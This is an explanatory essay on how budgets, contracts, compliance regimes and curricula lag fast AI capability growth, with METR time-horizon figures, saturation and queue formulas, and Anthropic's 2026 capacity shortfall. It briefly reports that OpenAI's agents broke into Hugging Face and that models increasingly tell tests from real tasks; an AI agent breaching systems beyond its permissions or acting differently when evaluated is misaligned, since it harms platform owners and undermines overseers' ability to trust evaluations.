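# When AI capability grows faster than institutions can respond: plans, contracts, compliance, education and safety teams

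## What the mismatch is and why it arises

In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for US federal civilian agencies, gave those agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws in their software. Earlier deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). In announcing the change, CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attack on systems that still lack it.

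The old deadline suited a certain speed of attack, and that speed was changing. Any institution that sets its budget, staffing or rules at fixed intervals can have the same problem while AI systems keep improving in between. The interval is the institution's planning cycle, such as a budget year or the time between two audits. Its response time runs from a change in AI capability to a working answer, and includes noticing the change, deciding what to do, finding the money and carrying out the decision. A capability jump is an improvement in AI capability that is large compared with what the institution planned for within one cycle. The same three months of progress may therefore be a jump for a university that revises its courses every four years but routine for a security team that reviews its tools every week.

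### What plans, contracts, rules and curricula have in common

A service-level agreement (SLA) is a promise, in a contract or an internal policy, to meet a stated measure such as uptime or days to repair a flaw. A compliance regime is a set of legal or contractual duties together with the standards, audits and penalties that enforce them. Like a budget or a school syllabus, both set some quantity now and leave it unchanged until the next review.

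| Arrangement | What people fix in advance | Typical wait until review | What has to stay roughly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Money and posts | One year | The workload resembles the forecast |
| SLA | Uptime, or days to repair a flaw | The length of the contract | Demand and attackers' speed stay within the range both parties had in mind |
| Compliance regime | Duties, and the tests that show whether a firm meets them | A year between audits, often several between revisions of the rules | The tests still measure the risk |
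| Curriculum | What students learn and how examiners test it | Several years | The skill is still worth testing, and the work handed in is still evidence of it |

Institutions have good reasons to keep commitments such as budgets and contracts fixed between reviews. A department cannot plan its hiring around a budget that changes every month, and a supplier cannot set a price for a contract whose terms keep changing. This works as long as circumstances change little between reviews.

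AI law already offers an example of the assumption failing. Some rules decide which duties apply to an AI model by whether the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can now also improve a model by spending more computing power while it works on an answer. A model can therefore stay below the threshold and still do more than the rule's drafters expected.

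Inside a team, the first sign of such a failure is often a backlog, which is work that has arrived but that nobody has handled. A team is saturated when work arrives at least as fast as the team can handle it. (Researchers also call a test saturated when it can no longer distinguish between stronger AI models.) Triage means sorting incoming work by urgency so that limited capacity goes to the most important cases first, as nurses do in an emergency department. An institution can also agree on a trigger, a measured condition that starts a chosen action whenever somebody observes it, whatever the date. For example, a town might evacuate its riverside streets once the water reaches a certain mark.

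### Three things that people call a jump

Fast but smooth growth can look sudden to anyone who checks rarely. An unpaid credit card debt grows by a similar percentage every month, but a borrower who opens only the December statement will be shocked by the total. Doubling time is a useful measure of this kind of growth. One AI quantity it can be applied to is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold within a budget year without an abrupt jump in any single week.

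A true break is different because the rate itself changes. Traffic through a village may grow by 2% a year for decades, then triple in the month a motorway exit opens nearby. Extending the old trend, however carefully, would not have predicted the new figure. The idea that invention can behave this way is old. *Social Change: An Analysis of Professor Ogburn's Culture Theory*, a 1924 review by the psychologist Floyd Allport, summarizes the theory in the sociologist William Ogburn's 1922 book, *Social Change, with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*. In Allport's summary, culture grows irregularly but roughly geometrically, and one invention can set off a spurt by making many later ones possible.

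Steady growth in capability can also have sudden consequences when it crosses a threshold. An AI system that can carry out nine of the ten steps in an attack may be of little use to an attacker who lacks the skill for the tenth. A modest improvement that supplies the missing step could matter more than all the earlier improvements.

An institution's best response depends on whether capability is growing smoothly, breaking from its trend or approaching a threshold. If growth is smooth, shorter cycles and honest extrapolation help. Extrapolation fails when the trend breaks, so the institution needs spare capacity that it can redirect. If there is a threshold, the main task is to find out where it is and how close capability has come to it. These cases are hard to tell apart from the inside, and published evidence does not always help. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes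 emerge unpredictably, which is consistent with both breaks and undiscovered thresholds.

Greater capability also does not immediately lead to greater use. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, notes that robots and other machines that run on general AI models may spread more slowly than the models' abilities suggest. Buyers have to find capital, certify safety, fit the machines into a site and redesign the work around them. After that, improvements could arrive by software update, faster than the institutions of a given sector can adjust. Slow early adoption is therefore weak evidence that later change will be slow. Some uses of AI also do not face these obstacles; a criminal, for example, can use a new hacking tool without waiting for safety certification.

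### Cultural lag, the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The complaint that institutions trail technology is more than a century old. In *Social Change, with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*, Ogburn (1922) observed that culture was changing faster than before, while the climate, the land and human biology were not. His hypothesis of cultural lag is that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. In modern times, material things such as machines usually change first, and laws, customs and organisations adapt later, after a period of maladjustment. Ogburn tested the hypothesis on compensation for workers hurt in industrial accidents and also applied it to taxation, the family and representative government.

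According to the biographical article *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn expected the strain to grow because most inventions combine existing ones, so a larger stock of inventions allows more combinations and accumulation tends to be exponential. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* includes two objections to his theory. Historians and sociologists, including Max Weber, argued that cultural change came before modern science and technology in Europe. The entry adds that a part of culture that "lags" need not simply catch up. This second objection matters for AI because a school that keeps handwritten essays after chatbots arrive may be behind, or it may have decided that writing by hand is worth teaching.

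David Collingridge's argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is about knowledge and control more than speed. As Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) summarise the dilemma in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, people can still intervene early in a technology's life but do not know what its effects will be, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Even a regulator who could pass a law overnight would face this problem, because early on they would have no reliable evidence to base the law on.

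The pacing problem is narrower. Carvão and colleagues describe it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and Gary Marchant and co-authors published a book on it in 2011. People have since used the term more broadly. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, records discussions in which participants applied it to governance in general, to safety research that advances more slowly than AI capability, and to the time it takes to write technical standards.

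These explanations call for different responses. If the problem is pacing, faster institutions are at least part of the solution. If it is Collingridge's dilemma, speed alone may make things worse, because a rule written quickly on thin evidence can lock a wrong assumption into law, a risk that Carvão and colleagues also raise. Ogburn's account is the broadest and explains why a gap is to be expected, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to hurry or wait. The federal repair deadline looks mostly like a pacing problem, because the danger of unrepaired software was already well known and only the time available to repair it was shrinking. The question of what schools should teach when AI can do the homework is closer to Collingridge's dilemma.

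### Why institutions are slow

An institution's response time is the sum of several delays with different causes. The delay in noticing a change, which Liu calls observational lag, is easy to overlook. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where mobile robots take over the carrying while workers go on picking, packing and checking. Everybody still has a job, so employment statistics don't capture the change in the work. Institutional lag is the delay after officials can see the change, and distributive lag is the delay before help reaches those who lose by it. Liu counts a lag as ended by a new enforceable duty, a formal review or funded support, but not by a public statement or a preliminary consultation.

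Institutions take time to decide because they consult people and follow due process. Officials who publish a draft rule and wait for comments learn from the people it will govern, who understand their own work better than the drafters do. Due process gives a person who faces a penalty the right to hear the accusation, answer it and appeal. A university that suspects a student of handing in a chatbot's essay owes the student this process, even if new models come out in the meantime. However, Carvão and colleagues recall the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that firms with a lot at stake have stronger reasons to influence rules than scattered consumers do, so a long comment period may mainly benefit those who can afford to comment.

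Public funding responds slowly because of a constitutional constraint. In most democracies, a department may spend only what the legislature has voted, and broadly for the purposes it approved. This keeps control of public funds with elected representatives, but a need that appears just after the budget closes can wait most of a year unless there is a reserve to draw on. Procurement then adds time for competitive bids and supplier checks, which guard against favouritism and waste. The specification may be a year out of date by the time the winning bidder delivers.

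After that, people have to learn the new way of working. The federal repair rule shows how long it can take to carry out a change after deciding on it. News that officials were considering a three-day deadline first appeared the month before they adopted it, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. CISA was already issuing binding directives of this kind, so it didn't have to wait for a new law. Even so, it gave agencies 180 days to begin using the new procedures, Federal News Network reported.

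Some delays have no such justification. Leaving a draft unsigned for three weeks protects nobody, and neither does having two offices ask a supplier for the same documents. When Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 that the US government update its risk plans for critical infrastructure every two years, his office pointed out that some of the plans had not been updated in a decade. The international standard for managing AI risk is a more mixed case. It took four to five years to write, which Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considered far too long, according to ITU. Experts from many countries presumably spent part of that time reaching agreement and part waiting for the next meeting, but the total does not show how much time each took.

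An institution can separately record how long somebody worked on each step and how long the step sat in a queue. Shortening the work may deprive someone of a hearing or remove a check, and people may then be less willing to accept the result. Cutting the time in the queue may require more staff, but it rarely takes anything away from anyone.

### The account in the International AI Safety Report 2026

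Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The subject of a law can therefore change while legislators are still working on it. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations advised on it.

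Slow procedure is only one cause of the mismatch. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. They also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. An outside regulator therefore starts late, however quickly it works. Test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and models now more often distinguish tests from real tasks. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a competitor that does not.

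Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that do not work or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. This closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma. He worried about a technology becoming too entrenched to change, and Bengio and colleagues also worry about entrenching an ineffective intervention.

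Their contrast between months and years is general and does not measure how far behind any particular ministry, school or auditor is. They also make no specific policy recommendations. They consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. An institution that chooses a longer or shorter planning cycle is therefore also guessing which of these will happen.

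## Measuring an institution's response time against AI growth

An institution with an annual budget assumes that its workload will stay close to the forecast for a year. It can check that assumption with a few dates from its own files and some short calculations. The four steps are dating a past response to AI, choosing the AI measure that drives the institution's work, calculating how much that measure grows in one planning cycle, and estimating when the work will exceed what the staff can handle. Choosing the measure is harder than the calculations and affects the result most.

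### Step 1: date a past response

An institution can best estimate how long it takes to notice a change, decide on a response, fund it and carry it out by looking at a case it has already been through. A university might use the first term in which students handed in chatbot essays, and a bank might use its first fraud with a cloned voice. Someone then looks for the five dates that mark where these four stages began and ended.

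| Date to find | Where to look | Stage that ends on this date |
|---|---|---|
| The new capability became available to the people who used it | Developers' release notes, news reports | None (the clock starts) |
| A member of staff first described its effect in writing | Emails, incident logs, minutes | Noticing |
| Someone with the authority to do so approved a response | Signed decisions, board minutes | Deciding |
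| Money or staff became available | Budget transfers, purchase orders | Funding |
| Staff handled the first case in the new way | Case files | Carrying out |

Written records are more reliable than memory, because people may remember worrying about a problem long before anyone raised it. Stages can overlap, for instance when a pilot starts before the money arrives, but the total still runs from the first date to the last. The lengths of the separate stages are useful only for finding the slowest one. Two or three cases are better than one, since in an emergency an institution may do in weeks what normally takes it a year.

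The three-day federal repair deadline gives a partial estimate of response time. A month passed between the first news of the deadline and its adoption, and agencies then had 180 days to start using the new procedures. That comes to about seven months for deciding on the change and carrying it out, not counting the time it took anyone to notice that attackers were getting faster. If AI capability doubles every four months, it more than triples in seven.

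Even specialists need time to notice a change in AI capability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a new one, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It also postpones or skips some models because its capacity is limited, and it has listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a published measurement. An institution that waits for a published score before it looks at its own work adds this delay to its response time.

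### Step 2: choose the measure that drives the workload

The right measure of AI growth depends on what creates an institution's work. A security team gets more work when attackers need less skill, so it should track the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. Models have been able to draft passable grant applications for years, so a grants office now needs to know how many applicants use them. An examination board mainly needs to know whether a current model can pass its papers, which it can test in an afternoon.

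An institution's own monthly count of incoming cases is the most direct measure, but it moves only after the change has arrived. Tracking an AI measure as well can give early warning, with the count as a check on it. If the two diverge for several months, the institution has probably chosen the wrong AI measure.

Success rates need particular care because they cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps.) That share doubled in seven months, but it cannot double twice more. For someone who has to take over the failed tasks, the number of failures is a more useful measure, and it fell from 77 to 54 in every hundred.

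Better AI would therefore reduce this person's work if the number of tasks stayed the same, but the work would increase if the number of tasks grew by more than about 43%. According to OpenAI's figures, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October. Spending is a rough guide to the number of tasks, but an institution that looked only at success rates would miss this growth.

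### Step 3: calculate growth per cycle

If T is the length of the planning cycle and d is the doubling time in the same unit, then

growth per cycle = 2^(T/d).

The exponent T/d is the number of doublings in one cycle. The table applies the formula to three published doubling times for the time horizon.

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
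| 89 days | 2.0x | 17x | about 5,000x |
| Four months | 1.7x | 8x | 512x |
| 196 days | 1.4x | 3.6x | 48x |

Nobody has good grounds to plan for 5,000-fold growth. The three-year column mainly shows that forecasts are of little use over the life of a long contract, because plausible growth rates give results that differ by a factor of a hundred.

The 89-day and 196-day figures come from METR (2026). To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

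In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Four months is close to the 131-day figure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months as the pace in METR's original plot. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time.

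The 89-day figure is the least certain of these. METR's estimate for the same period was 109 days before it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, removed some flawed tasks, and changed some of the models in the comparison. The revision raised the implied growth from about 10x to 17x a year, and METR gives no margin of error for either figure. For the trend since 2023, METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which means growth of between about 5x and 11x a year. All these figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

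The human times are another weakness. Of the 31 tasks that METR expected to take a person eight hours or more, only five had measured times, and the rest had estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

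This helps planners, because the growth formula needs only the doubling time. However, ErnestScribbler varied the human times and kept METR's tasks. When METR itself changed the tasks, the post-2024 doubling time fell by nearly a fifth. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time.

Equal proportional increases in task length may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend that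 includes those years may exaggerate how quickly later models' time horizons can keep doubling.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence from tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. Models were weaker where a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff found none of them useful. The fast doubling times therefore apply best to work that a computer can check, such as code that can be tested by running it. They may not describe the help AI can give an ethics committee's applicants.

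Forecasters disagree about whether the pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. By contrast, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a METR researcher's January forecasts for software engineering in 2026, which the researcher found much too conservative a month later. It makes sense for an institution to run the formula at both a slow rate and a fast rate and see whether its decision changes.

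### Step 4: estimate when the team saturates

If a team's load doubles every d months, the team saturates after

t = d × log2(capacity / current load).

A hypothetical team receives 80 cases a month and can handle 100, which leaves a fifth of its time to spare, a margin most managers would be comfortable with. If the load doubles every four months, the team reaches capacity after 4 × log2(100/80), or about 1.3 months.

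By the end of the year, 640 cases are arriving each month. Over the twelve months, the team has received about 3,232 cases and closed about 1,187, leaving a backlog of about 2,045. Clearing it would take about 20 months even if no new cases arrived. With L for the current load and C for capacity, the backlog at the end of a cycle T is (L × d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − C/L) − C × (T − t).

The team starts so close to its limit that its saturation date barely depends on which METR figure it uses. It saturates in 0.9 months if its load doubles every 89 days, and in 2.1 months if the load doubles every 196 days. The choice of figure affects the backlog after a year far more, with about 4,270 cases at the faster rate and 780 at the slower one. A manager can therefore be fairly confident that the team will need help within the quarter, but will have little idea how much.

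Hiring also delays saturation less than one might expect. If the team doubles its capacity to 200 cases a month, it saturates after 5.3 months instead of 1.3. The extra four months are exactly one doubling time, and a team of any size gains the same by doubling its capacity.

The calculation assumes that every case takes the same effort and that cases stay in the queue until someone handles them. In a real office, applicants give up and staff start closing cases after a quick glance. The 2,045 cases might never appear in a spreadsheet, and managers could think the team is coping when the quality of its work has dropped.

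Delays also rise before the team reaches its limit. The simplest queue formula is

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

It applies to a team that takes cases in order, where the gaps between arrivals and the time needed to handle each case both vary at random. The response time includes waiting and handling.

| Cases arriving per month | Average time in the system, at a capacity of 100 | When the example team reaches this load |
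|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | Now |
| 90 | 3 days | After 0.7 months |
| 95 | 6 days | After 1.0 month |
| 99 | 30 days | After 1.2 months |

Going from 80 to 90 cases adds a day and a half, while going from 95 to 99 adds more than three weeks, because cases come in clusters. A team with spare time can clear the surplus from a busy week during the next quiet one. At 95% of capacity, it has few quiet hours left, so a new cluster tends to arrive before the team has cleared the last one. The team also cannot save unused hours from a slow week for later.

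The formula describes a team whose load has long been constant. The example team goes from 95 to 99 cases in about a week, so its delays would at first be shorter than those in the table, then keep rising after the team reaches capacity. Even so, the age of open cases is a better warning sign than the number closed, because an overloaded team closes 100 cases every month, which looks like its best performance.

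### Steady progress and sudden effects

The worked example assumed that the load doubles as fast as AI capability. Testing that assumption starts with measuring capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, depending on the period measured, and Epoch's own estimate in September 2026 was 14.

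Nothing in those figures looks like a jump, partly because of the scale. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or eightfold growth. An official who sees a straight line on Epoch's chart and a colleague who sees task lengths doubling every four months may therefore be looking at the same progress.

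Steady progress also produced abrupt changes in work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers documented on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up significantly after its response to the incident. A staffing plan extrapolated from the first half of the year would have been wrong for the second. No one could have predicted the date from the index, because it measures general ability and doesn't show which new ability will cause trouble.

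Some evidence suggests that the steady trend has broken, at least inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation at the company, which develops the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall judgement as a wider range, between 1.3 and 3 times.

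Differences of this size matter because the growth rate is in the exponent. A measure that grows eightfold in a year would grow about 15-fold at 1.3 times that rate, 64-fold at twice the rate, and 512-fold at three times the rate. These numbers only illustrate the formula, but they show why an institution cannot treat "about twice as fast" as a small correction.

The evidence for the speed-up has gaps. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought too much was missing and a METR employee who wanted far more concrete evidence. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

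It is also unclear whether AI capability only jumped once or also began growing faster. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could support the view that capability jumped with Claude Mythos and otherwise grew at an unchanged rate, although he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits the same data with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep.

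A step and a steeper slope require different plans. A single step that doubled the example team's load would saturate it at once, but a one-off increase in capacity would restore its old position. A steeper slope shortens the doubling time, so every later increase in capacity lasts for less time than it would have before the change. Most institutions do not encounter unreleased models in their daily work, so acceleration inside a developer is an early warning of what may arrive some months later.

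### Whether capability becomes workload

Test scores can imply far more capability than AI shows in ordinary work. Naam compares the task lengths implied by the Epoch index with data on AI use inside Google and OpenAI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The index implied tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

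A fixed gap would only delay the effect. If task length doubled every four months, real work would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. But that is a short record from one company, and researchers may also have given harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

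Adoption has been slower still among firms in general. The share of US firms that use AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, the share would double in about 28 months. If the example team's cases came from firms that use AI and rose in proportion to that share, the team would saturate after about nine months, and its backlog at the end of the year would be about 12 cases instead of 2,045.

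This change of measure affects the example more than any dispute over METR's statistics. But the Census figure counts a firm once, whether one employee uses AI or all of them do, so it can miss growth among existing users. At OpenAI, daily usage by researchers at the 90th percentile more than doubled in one month. An office that deals with a few heavy users could be overwhelmed even if the national adoption rate barely changes.

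### The "normal technology" argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, the adoption of those products, and their spread through the economy. A model can improve overnight, but a hospital still has to find out whether it is safe, train staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. They compare AI with electricity, which brought factories large productivity gains only decades after the first electric motors, once owners had redesigned buildings and working methods around the motors.

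They also doubt that test scores measure usefulness well, since the easiest abilities to test are often not the ones that make a professional valuable. METR's November results fit this view. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

One reply is that people adopt AI without waiting for their employers. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that individual professionals were already using chatbots in fields where formal adoption is expected to be slow. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Use was uneven, with rates above 50% in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and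 Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but has hardly changed how they work.

Another reply is that AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own products. If AI speeds up AI research, capability can accelerate even while hospitals and factories adopt it slowly. METR's findings at Anthropic support this possibility, although the redactions make it hard to say how strongly. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

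How much time slow adoption gives an institution depends on who sends it work. A labour inspectorate gains time if its cases come from factories that install new systems. A university gains much less, because students can start using a new model on the day of its release, while a committee still has to change the examination rules. The reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give for slow adoption are also reasons why institutions take so long to respond.

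### Indicators of lag

A past case shows how long an institution once took to respond, but somebody also has to keep measuring response times. Liu proposes indicators for observational, institutional and distributive lag. These indicators are meant for whole sectors, but a single office can adapt them.

For observational lag, Liu would record how often firms report, how late the reports arrive and what share of deployments standard reporting covers. He would measure institutional lag from a verified signal to the official response, and distributive lag from the first measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support.

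The share of deployments that firms report matters as much as the response times. A ministry that responds within a month to every deployment it knows about still has a serious lag if firms report only one deployment in ten. The starting point of each measurement matters too. Institutional lag starts only when somebody has verified the signal, so an office that takes a year to verify it can still look quick on that indicator. Publishing the observational lag alongside it would show the delay.

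Liu suggests that a warehouse operator could record the number and operating hours of its robots, workers' hours by type of task, changes in the workforce and safety incidents. A university could record how many suspected chatbot cases it receives, how long it takes to confirm one and what share of courses report any. Liu proposes testing the warehouse indicators in pilots, so there is no established benchmark for a good result. Until there is one, an institution can compare its total response time with the time its incoming cases take to double.

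## Annual plans and the service contracts that depend on them

When demand exceeds the forecast behind an annual plan, the institution runs short of staff or equipment, and so do customers who planned around its service. This happened to Anthropic in 2026. Its customers include companies, schools and public bodies, many of which budget by the year.

### Anthropic's capacity plan for 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference in May 2026 that the company had planned for anything from slight growth to a tenfold increase within a year. Revenue and usage instead grew in the first quarter at a rate that would multiply them by 80 in a year, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. Amodei blamed this growth for the company's "difficulties with compute" (computing power).

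If both rates are steady, demand after t years is (80/10)^t times the planned level.

| Time since the plan began | Planned level | Level at the 80x rate | Demand relative to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.7x |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.9 | 2.8x |
| 9 months | 5.6 | 27 | 4.8x |
| 12 months | 10 | 80 | 8x |

Only the first row describes growth that Anthropic reported. It roughly fits the company's revenue run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year), which rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April, according to Deccan Herald's *Anthropic's CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*. The last row would have meant a run rate of about $720 billion, and Amodei said he hoped for "more normal numbers". But demand at 1.7 times the most optimistic end of the plan was enough to cause trouble.

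Because of the shortage, customers faced usage limits, restricted access and waiting times, for which Amodei apologised, according to Infobae's *La IA crece más rápido de lo que su propio creador puede* (2026). Anthropic had already acknowledged in April that demand was straining its infrastructure and making the service less reliable, especially at peak hours, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *Director ejecutivo antropico dice que el crecimiento de 80 veces*. A customer who reaches a usage limit has to stop work, but the supplier's uptime figure stays the same because the limit doesn't count as an outage.

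Anthropic then rented all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre belonging to SpaceX, which also owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. The deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and let it raise the limits for some users of its coding tool. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports a price of $1.25 billion a month. Blockport's *Anthropic Says 80x Growth After Taking Over Colossus 1* puts the site at over 300 megawatts, available within weeks. A larger arrangement with Google and Broadcom, for 3.5 gigawatts, begins only in 2027. Anthropic could get less than a tenth of that amount quickly, and only because a competitor had a finished data centre to rent out.

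Money alone would probably not have solved the problem sooner, because construction takes time even when funding is available. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power at the leading AI companies.

### Forecasts and results

Anthropic also had good reason not to buy much more capacity in advance. Running short annoys customers, but buying far too much could end the company. In February 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as saying that if growth came a year late, or reached 5x a year instead of 10x, "then you go bankrupt." A company that buys for 80x growth and gets 10x has to pay for eight times the capacity it can use.

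Anthropic underestimated how much people would pay to use AI. Amodei was worrying about slow growth in the same quarter that growth ran at 80x. The METR researcher instead underestimated what AI could do, and made January forecasts for software engineering that were far too low. A planner can predict capability correctly and still get demand wrong, because a modest improvement in a model may make it useful to many more customers.

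Two misses by well-informed people do not show that forecasts of AI are usually too low, because surprising errors get more attention than forecasts that turn out about right. Some analysts expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and a plan that doubled every forecast would do badly if they were right. Even in November, after most of the year had passed, Amodei told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much computing power Anthropic needed, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

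### Uptime and usage limits

A customer's protection against such a shortage depends on its contract. The best-known clause covers uptime, the share of time the service works.

| Uptime | Outage allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |

OpenAI sells the 99.9% uptime guarantee to large customers who reserve capacity in advance. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* lists 99.5% uptime for pay-as-you-go customers. The reserved service also guarantees speed. For GPT-5.5, the median request must run at more than 50 tokens per second 99% of the time, measured over five-minute periods. (Tokens are short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) Since the measure is a median, almost half the requests in a period can be slower.

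Customers buy this capacity in units for at least 30 days. A unit of GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day and covers 50,000 tokens per minute, so the smallest purchase costs $22,500. This protects a customer when other customers' usage grows, but it doesn't cover growth in the customer's own usage beyond the units it bought.

OpenAI also sells faster processing for individual requests at a higher price. In the company forum thread *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, one participant interpreted the rules to mean that a customer whose usage rose from 200,000 to more than 300,000 tokens a minute within 15 minutes could fall back to standard service, without the speed guarantee. A buyer should ask whether this is correct, because the guarantee is most useful when usage rises suddenly.

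A supplier can meet its uptime figure and still fail at a bad time. Suppose all 43 minutes of outage fall within the working hours of an office open eight hours a day, 22 days a month. The office's uptime during those hours is then 99.6%. The published figure may not describe a customer's experience at all. OpenAI's status page, *Investigating unexpected usage limit resets*, warns that it averages availability across all customers, models and types of error. A customer therefore needs its own log of failed and slow requests, including those that failed because it had reached a limit.

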